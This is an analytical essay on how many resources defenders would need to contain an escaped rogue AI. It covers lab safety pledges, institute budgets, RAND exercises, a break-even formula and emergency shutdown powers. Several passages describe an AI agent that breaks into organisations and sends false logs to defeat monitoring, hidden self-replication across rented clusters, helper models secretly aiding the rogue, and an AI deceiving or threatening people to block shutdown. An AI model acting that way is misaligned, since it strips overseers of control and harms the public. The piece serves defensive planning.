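Companies can also deliver less than they pledge. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

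The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023. By Friar's figures, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity that year. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, so even if the company had kept its promise in full, the pledge would have amounted to about 2% of its capacity in 2025.

OpenAI's 2026 monitoring overhead is better evidence than its 2023 pledge because it estimates the resources used by a system already in operation. The overhead will also grow as OpenAI runs more of the work it monitors. But both figures come from OpenAI, which could narrow the monitoring or reduce the resources it uses without outsiders noticing for some time.

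It is therefore safer to estimate what a developer would contribute in an emergency from the chips, staff and money it has already moved. An announced percentage needs a date, a clear statement of what it is a percentage of, and a way for outsiders to check it.

### Safety research and government institutes

Safety seems to make up a few per cent of AI research, although the available counts measure publications rather than spending. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) put the share at 1–3% and urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

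These counts are weak evidence of how much of the laboratories' work goes to safety. A company has commercial reasons to hide its methods for building better models and fewer reasons to hide its safety research, so publications could overstate safety's share. They could also understate it, because much of the security work that followed the 2026 incidents is engineering that will never appear in a journal. Safety's share of compute may also be quite different from its share of papers, since one training run can use more chips than hundreds of small safety experiments.

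Automation could allow more safety work without a matching increase in staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It notes that such a system could also work on safety or defend against dangerous AI agents. If so, a laboratory could switch much of its research capacity to defence in an emergency, provided it still trusted the systems doing the research. That trust would be harder to justify if one of the laboratory's own models had caused the emergency.

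Governments have committed very little to institutes that study these risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded of the three in this table, has reported funding of £66 million a year.

| Institute | Funding | Approximate share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 0.002% |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | 0.0003% a year |
| United States | up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 | 0.00003% |

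These figures date from 2024 and 2025, so the budgets may have grown since. They also leave out spending by intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and the British institute has access to public supercomputers on top of its budget. Even if the true British total were ten times as large, it would be 0.02% of GDP, about the same share as the United States spends on preparing for health emergencies. Most of the money pays for research and for testing models, which could help defenders recognise a rogue AI but would not remove it from servers.

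### Officials facing a simulated rogue AI

Small budgets would matter less if governments had plans for expanding them quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this in 2025 with four two-hour exercises about a "robot insurgency", reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who consider national security decisions for the US president.

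| Exercise | Current or former government officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, so only the last exercise resembled a real meeting of officials. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, which makes small differences between the groups hard to interpret. The findings all four groups shared are more informative.

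The scenario began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted life across the country. Similar attacks occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

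Before the cause was known, the groups argued over who had attacked, because what to do about China depended on the answer. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted to include China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China within days to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it.

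A mistake about who attacked could therefore waste most of a large mobilization. Suppose the defenders in the 99-to-1 contest mobilize 4% of their resources but send three quarters of this to deter a state that had nothing to do with the attack. That would leave 1% to use against the rogue AI, and they would lose their lead. Even defenders who identified the attacker correctly would not use everything against it, since participants also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

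Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so governments could start on them before settling that question. Participants listed stronger protection for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. Uncertainty did not always lead participants to wait, because fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive and disruptive action.

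Attribution has been easier in the real incidents of 2026, largely because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records. 北京商报 reports that two companies did not notice Claude models had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. If a rogue AI ran on stolen or rented computers, developers might have no record of what it did, and victims who noticed nothing could not contribute to the defence.

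The participants wanted to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but thought the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines belonged to private companies or came from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need.

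Similar gaps appeared when participants tried to fight the agents directly. All four groups wanted to counterattack, but they did not know which options would work. These ranged from isolating a single data centre to disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to coordinate. AI companies had much of the necessary expertise, so participants considered quickly forming some kind of partnership with them.

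Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The officials in both groups failed to agree on what citizens should do to help, whereas in the pandemic people could at least protect themselves by staying at home.

RAND asked participants which capabilities they lacked, so a long list is unsurprising and does not prove that every item is worth buying. The exercises also did not measure how much money or compute participants would commit. Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they were judging a scenario in which the agents had already spread around the world. The same government might do much better against an AI confined to a few data centres.

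The missing plans would delay mobilization no matter how much Congress was willing to spend. A president could ask for $100 billion within a week, but agencies would still need to learn who owned the affected machines, how to reach the owners over a secure line, and what to tell them to switch off. The agreement between Trump and Xi could eventually provide the channel to China that participants in every exercise wanted, if the two governments prepare it before a crisis.

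### What would be worth spending

The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much defence would be worth buying, which the developers' spending and the exercises don't show. His comparison with Covid-19 gave a benchmark of about 4% of GDP. He also works from what people would pay to avoid dying. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

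That last condition carries most of the weight. Spending is worthwhile only if

reduction in the risk of death > cost per person ÷ value of a life

American GDP is about $90,000 per head, so spending 1% of it costs each person $900 a year, or $18,000 over twenty years. Dividing by $10 million gives 0.0018, so the programme has to lower everyone's risk of death by at least 0.18 percentage points. The table applies this calculation, which ignores discounting and growth, to other amounts.

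| Yearly spending | Cost per person over 20 years | Required cut in the risk of death | As a share of a 1% risk | As a share of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | $1,800 | 0.018 points | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1% of GDP | $18,000 | 0.18 points | 18% | 1.8% |
| 5% of GDP | $90,000 | 0.9 points | 90% | 9% |

Spending 5% of GDP makes sense at a 1% risk only if it removes nearly all of the danger, while at a 10% risk removing a tenth is enough. People who disagree about the right budget may therefore agree on the value of a life and differ only about how large the risk is or how much of it spending can remove.

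Whether to spend anything depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk, as it does for a company in the Gordon–Loeb model. Spending $1 billion costs just under $3 for each of about 340 million Americans, and is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least one in 3.4 million. That seems a small reduction to require when many experts consider the catastrophe fairly likely, but a programme that has no effect would not achieve it, however little it cost.

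Jones's full model varies the assumptions and, for most of the scenarios and parameter combinations considered, justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. That would be roughly $300 billion a year in the United States. The result depends on assumptions about the risk and about how effective the spending would be, so it does not establish that 1% would be well spent in practice.

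Nobody has measured how much safety an extra billion dollars buys, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. There might also be too few people who know how to use the money. American factories stood idle in 1942 for lack of parts, and a sudden $300 billion for AI safety could similarly bid up the pay of a few thousand specialists without producing much more protection. A smaller budget that rises over several years would waste less, but the money would arrive later.

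The $10 million figure is also less reliable here than in its usual applications. It comes mostly from how people trade money against very small risks, and nobody could pay many times their annual income to avoid larger ones. Lowering the value to $5 million would double every required reduction in the table, but spending 1% of GDP would still pay for itself if it removed 36% of a 1% risk or 3.6% of a 10% risk.

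Uncertainty about how well spending works is a better reason to vary it than to avoid it. The RAND participants expected money to achieve little once the agents had spread everywhere, but they could name inexpensive preparations, such as a secure line to network operators and a list of systems to disconnect first. Governments could test these in exercises before paying for anything larger. A dollar probably buys much more protection before a rogue AI escapes than afterward, when most defenders would be most willing to spend it.

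## Estimating the share that would go to containing a rogue AI

Defenders must mobilize a larger share of their resources if the rogue AI is bigger, if defence takes more effort than attack, or if much of their effort goes to the wrong place. One formula combines these three quantities:

- A is the rogue AI's share of all resources, all of which it uses.
- k is the defensive effort needed to offset one unit of attack.
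- q is the fraction of the defenders' mobilized effort that bears on the rogue AI.

The defenders own 1 − A of all resources. If they mobilize a share m, the effort that reaches the rogue AI is (1 − A)·m·q, and they need k·A. Setting the two equal gives the break-even share:

m* = A·k ÷ ((1 − A)·q)

Suppose k is 3 and q is 0.5, though nobody has measured either. If the rogue AI has 1% of all resources, the defenders need to mobilize 0.03 ÷ 0.495, or about 6%, of their resources. That is roughly twice the share of GDP that the United States spends on its military.

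The requirement rises quickly if the AI grows. In the next table, the AI starts with 0.1% of all resources and doubles its share every two months, which is also an assumption.

| Months since escape | Rogue AI's share | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 41% |
| 14 | 12.8% | 88% |

About ten days after month 14, the AI's share of all resources passes one seventh, and even defenders who mobilize everything do not have enough to contain it. In general, this happens once the AI's share, A, exceeds q ÷ (k + q).

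The result is sensitive to every input. The next table changes the 1% example.

| Change | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None (A = 1%, k = 3, q = 0.5) | 6.1% |
| A = 0.1% | 0.6% |
| A = 5% | 32% |
| k = 1 | 2.0% |
| k = 10 | 20% |
| q = 0.9 | 3.4% |
| q = 0.25 | 12% |
| k = 10 and q = 0.25 | 40% |

### Choosing the inputs

The value of k depends heavily on whether defenders can find the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has reached only a few data centres that authorities can easily locate and shut off. Stopping one that has spread across personal computers would be much harder. Suppose offsetting a unit of the AI's resources takes 0.1 units of effort in a known data centre and 10 units anywhere else. If the AI's resources are split evenly between the two, k is about 5, nearly all of it from the half outside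 known data centres.

If defenders misidentify the attacker, q falls. For example, if three quarters of their effort goes to deterring an innocent state, q is at most 0.25. It also falls if defenders have to leave some of their own AI systems idle because they don't trust those systems.

The growth rate is easier to judge in chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. A rogue AI with 0.1% of that compute would have the equivalent of 16,000 H100s, or 2,000 eight-chip servers. Global AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the year after the escape, 6.4% of the total would be about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, 192 times what the AI started with. That is more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and it would draw more than 3 gigawatts if the chips were as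 efficient as OpenAI's.

An AI would struggle to grow that much in a year while staying hidden, so the 41% requirement is closer to a bad case than a forecast. If the AI's share doubled every four months instead, it would reach 0.8% after a year, and the defenders would need to mobilize 4.8%.

### What strategy-stealing takes for granted

The researcher Jessica Taylor bases an argument on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that a group of humans can gain about as much influence as an unaligned AI of similar size. If humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then each group ends up with as much influence as the AI, and humans keep 99% of the total.

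The symmetry requires the majority to use its resources. This premise is easy to miss because the assumption compares groups only by size. Christiano discusses it as the last of eleven ways the assumption could fail. If the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future while humans spend a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

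If influence is proportional to the resources each side uses, the AI's share of influence is

A ÷ (A + (1 − A)·m)

If A is 1% and humans use 10% of their resources, the AI gets 9% of the influence. If they use 2%, it gets 34%, and if they use 1%, it gets half.

A military burden is the wrong input for this formula because saving, investment and education also increase people's influence over the future, and countries spend far more on those than on their armed forces. Christiano thought the problem would probably be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gaining resources. A majority could also take back some of the AI's advantage, for example by taxing savers.

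That reply is less convincing for containment, because the contest may be over in months, and a factory that raises a country's income in ten years wouldn't help find a rogue AI in that time. Two of the other ways the assumption could fail also matter here. Unaligned AIs might form one efficient coalition while humans could not, and an AI that doesn't need a healthy environment could threaten people with an engineered plague, which people couldn't threaten in return because they would be victims too.

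Christiano concludes that, in practice, a large coalition can stop a minority from doing harm rather than having to copy its strategies. Containment, which attempts this, is less demanding than matching the AI in 99 separate groups, but the majority still has to mobilize more than the break-even share.

### Who could redirect compute

Five developers used about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column compares each developer's compute with the total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

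| User | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
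| Everyone else | about 9.9 million | – | 62% |

The total is uncertain because nobody knows how long it takes to put new chips into service. If the delay is longer, the total could be as low as 12 million, which would raise the five developers' share to about half. Their share has probably grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

A few managers could therefore reassign a lot of compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running models for customers. If the other four developers divide theirs the same way, which is a guess, the five could move half of their compute without cutting off customers. That would free about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the world total. With k at 3 and q at 0.5, this would match a rogue AI with about 3% of all compute.

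The developers don't own most of these chips. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some of those companies sell access to the developers' models through their own services, and a developer may be unable to redirect the chips used for those services. The estimates change by around 10–25% depending on whether this compute is counted.

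Contracts also limit how quickly owners can take back chips they have rented out. In 2026 Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. A rogue AI that doubled every two months would almost triple during a 90-day notice period. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk also claimed a right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but that right does not appear in the press release.

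Cloud companies can cut off a customer much faster than they can reclaim a data centre for their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes suspending accounts as a common practice that regulators could already rely on. The main weakness of suspension is that customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and providers cannot control chips that customers keep on their own premises.

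Suspending an account shrinks A, while moving chips to defence raises m. Most of the emergency powers that governments have or want work by shrinking A. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach, members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would make leading AI companies build a shutdown mechanism (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*), which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). More shutdown proposals followed in California and Congress in November, but none of them was law by November 23 (Bureau of AI, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*).

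Some other countries already have such powers. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a South Korean law under which the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. China also has rules for stopping AI systems, but their purpose is to control information. An American order would not directly apply to chips in either country, so defenders would need foreign governments to act at about the same time.

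American officials could not count on stopping a rogue AI by cutting its power either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power quickly. If companies refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Even a court order might not stop the AI, because backup generators and batteries can keep a data centre running. On-site power did this in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

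### Hours to reassign, months to notice

Existing chips can change tasks within hours, which no factory in 1942 could do. OpenAI showed part of this in July 2026, when it immediately stopped running some of its most advanced models. With software and staff ready, a developer could skip most of the conversion and expansion that delayed wartime mobilization.

Automatic measures could be faster still. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as when groups of AI agents interact too fast for people to oversee. These would work like automatic halts in stock markets and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors, and companies could install them now with little political difficulty. An AI that deliberately resists control would adapt to them, so for that case he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures.

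But neither kind of speed helps until someone knows there is an emergency. If an AI doubles its share every two months, a one-day delay raises the break-even share by only about 1% and a one-week delay by about 8%, but a four-month delay quadruples it. Shortening the time to reassign chips from a week to an hour therefore helps much less than finding the AI a few months earlier.

In Colgan and colleagues' scenario for those months, a medium-sized company adapts a leading model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates login credentials that nobody has a full list of. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives the developer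 no control over the adapted version or the machines.

Running a model also takes far less compute than training it, so defenders would have to search the many small sites that could host an agent as well as the few large ones that could have trained it.

Once defenders recognize the threat, they still have to decide which AI systems can help. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would break into infected computers and remove the rogue AI. The hunter/killer AI would have to beat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer warns that the restrictions that keep it safe could make it too weak to win.

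However, defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing time from scattered machines and fight their defences to keep it. This advantage could make up for the restrictions if an AI's capability depends mostly on its compute.

The doubts are greater if the rogue AI is a copy of a developer's best model. The developer would want to use the same model to fight it, but other copies might share whatever fault made the first one go rogue. An older model would be safer but probably less effective. If such doubts lowered q from 0.5 to 0.3, the break-even share in the 1% example would rise from 6% to 10%. A helper that secretly worked for the rogue AI would do more damage than an idle one, because its compute would count towards A.

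### Late and small, or large and fast

Colgan and colleagues give the best reasons to expect a late and small response, though they do not estimate how much defenders would mobilize. They identify four ways the usual responses could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has taken over the monitoring and login systems, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four would be very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a hostile AI would try to bring them about, and a capable one could do so by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved.

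Free riding among the victims would weaken the response further. *Technical Requirements* adds that governments may not become concerned enough to consider halting dangerous AI until after an emergency. On this view, the first large budgets would arrive when the AI was already many times its original size.

Colgan and colleagues base their argument on a scenario involving a moderately dangerous AI, but they accept that officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilization were at stake.

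Christiano expects the opposite, remarking that a majority can simply stop a minority. The best evidence for his view is that people respond strongly to dangers they can see. Most of the fall in American shopping during the pandemic was voluntary, and states under attack have raised their military burdens by more than 30 percentage points in two years. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) report in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that after the AI incidents of summer 2026, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. A government that acted drastically after an attack would therefore start with considerable public support, and it could use chips that already exist.

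However, people commit no resources by answering a poll, and a bill does not itself set a budget. Klaassen and Frazier point out that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would switch off and when it would be justified. The resources companies have committed so far are more encouraging, but those companies were dealing with their own models and could search their own records.

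Gruetzemacher offers a way to reconcile the two expectations. He sorts measures against a hostile AI into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Likely cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems as a countermeasure | Limited |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying the AI access to compute, international action | Extreme |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, justified only to prevent something worse |

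Leaders are more likely to authorize the most damaging measures if they know that the harm will be manageable. Reserves of food, medicine and backup power could therefore speed up mobilization, even though they do nothing to a rogue AI directly. Without them, a government that fully understood the danger might still hesitate to switch off the networks that hospitals depend on.

### When a larger share would not help

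In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argue that rogue AI agents could earn money, acquire chips and spread across many hidden clusters of computers. If the agents were competent at staying anonymous, authorities would probably fail to find most of the clusters, so extra resources might not defeat the agents. When defenders can't find their target, their effort has a q close to zero in the formula, and the break-even share can exceed 100% even for a small AI.

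Defenders could instead attack everything at once, but Vermeer shows that this might go very badly. He examined three options the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

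The pulses might still fail to damage the AI's chips. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar shielding. Power lines are more vulnerable, so defenders could black out cities while leaving many of the chips intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and launch their own.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also unreliable. One method is to disable the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But many networks keep local copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Disabling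 the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. It would not remove the AI from any computer, though, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools, either an AI that hunts the rogue AI or self-copying programs that use up the computing time it needs. He considers this more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. None of the three seems reliable to him, and he concludes that prevention and advance coordination matter most.

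These measures are worth using only if they hurt the AI more than the defenders. Suppose a shutdown halves the resources the AI can use, but also halves what the defenders can mobilize. The ratio between the two sides' resources stays the same, so the defenders have badly damaged their own economy without gaining an advantage. Mobilizing a larger share for such a measure could even make things worse.

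METR makes a strong case that defenders could not remove every copy, but a weaker one that the hidden copies could grow large enough to win. Two thousand servers could fit into ordinary buildings around the world, but 3.1 million H100-equivalents would fill almost 400,000 servers, and the customers, deliveries and electricity bills for that many would be difficult to disguise. The share of resources that defenders mobilize therefore affects how large the AI can grow, even if no share is enough to eliminate it.

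Defenders would still have work to do after stopping a rogue AI's growth. Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralization, which means eliminating the threat before defenders lift their restrictions. A contained AI might leave inactive copies on scattered devices and start again when the networks come back. Defenders might then have to continue some of the effort for years, much as counterterrorism spending continued after the attacks that prompted it.

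### Low, middle and high scenarios

The scenarios below give the share of the defenders' compute that goes to the emergency. All the figures are judgements, based where possible on earlier responses. The starting value of 0.02% is about the share of revenue that companies with security chiefs spend on AI security tools.

| Months since escape | Low | Middle | High | Needed if the AI doubles every 4 months | Needed if it doubles every 2 months |
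|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 0.3% | 6% | 20% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 10% | 20% | 4.8% | 41% |

The last two columns assume that the AI starts with 0.1% of all compute, that k is 3 and q is 0.5, and that nothing slows the AI down. The AI should stop growing once defenders pass the break-even share, so the later rows matter only if defenders have not yet passed that share.

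In the low scenario, the AI avoids spectacular damage and experts argue over whether criminals are responsible. Spending rises slowly to about 0.5%, similar to the increase, as a share of GDP, in American counterterrorism spending after 2001. Defenders never catch up, even with the slower AI.

In the middle scenario, obvious damage appears after about three months. Developers move some of their research compute to containment, and governments follow. By the end of the year, the defenders have mobilized 10% of their resources. Russia and Israel each spent a somewhat smaller share of GDP on their militaries in 2025. The defenders stop the slower AI within six months but fall steadily further behind the faster one.

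The high scenario requires early detection and prepared developers. The developers move about a quarter of their research compute by month three and nearly all of it by month six, which produces the 20% ceiling. To exceed that, they would have to cut off customers or bring in other chip owners. The defenders pass both break-even shares by month three, so they would probably never need the full 20%.

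The middle scenario seems the best guess for an AI that causes visible harm within a few months. It accounts for how quickly chips can change tasks, and for the months people lost in most earlier emergencies before they agreed on what was happening. The low scenario is more likely for an AI that stays quiet.

Different values of k can change the outcome of each scenario:

- With k at 0.1, because the AI is confined to known data centres, even the low response stops the slower AI by month three.
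- With k at 1, the middle response also stops the faster AI by month six.
- With k at 10, the middle response fails against both, and the high response needs until month six to stop the faster one.

Several kinds of evidence would make the high scenario more plausible. The most useful would be timed exercises in which developers and cloud companies actually switch a large block of chips to hunting a simulated rogue AI. It would also help to have contracts that let owners reassign chips within hours in an emergency, tests showing that a developer's models reliably detect and report misbehaving copies of themselves, and a record of victims finding intrusions within days without a developer telling them.

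More cases like the New South Wales intrusion, which took months to come to light, would favour the low scenario. So would a serious incident after which companies soon returned all their chips to ordinary work.

The choice between the two growth rates depends on how many chips an AI could rent or steal without anyone noticing. *Technical Requirements* proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing websites. If tests showed that capable agents could get past such checks and rent thousands of chips, the faster growth rate would become more plausible, and the middle response would no longer be enough.
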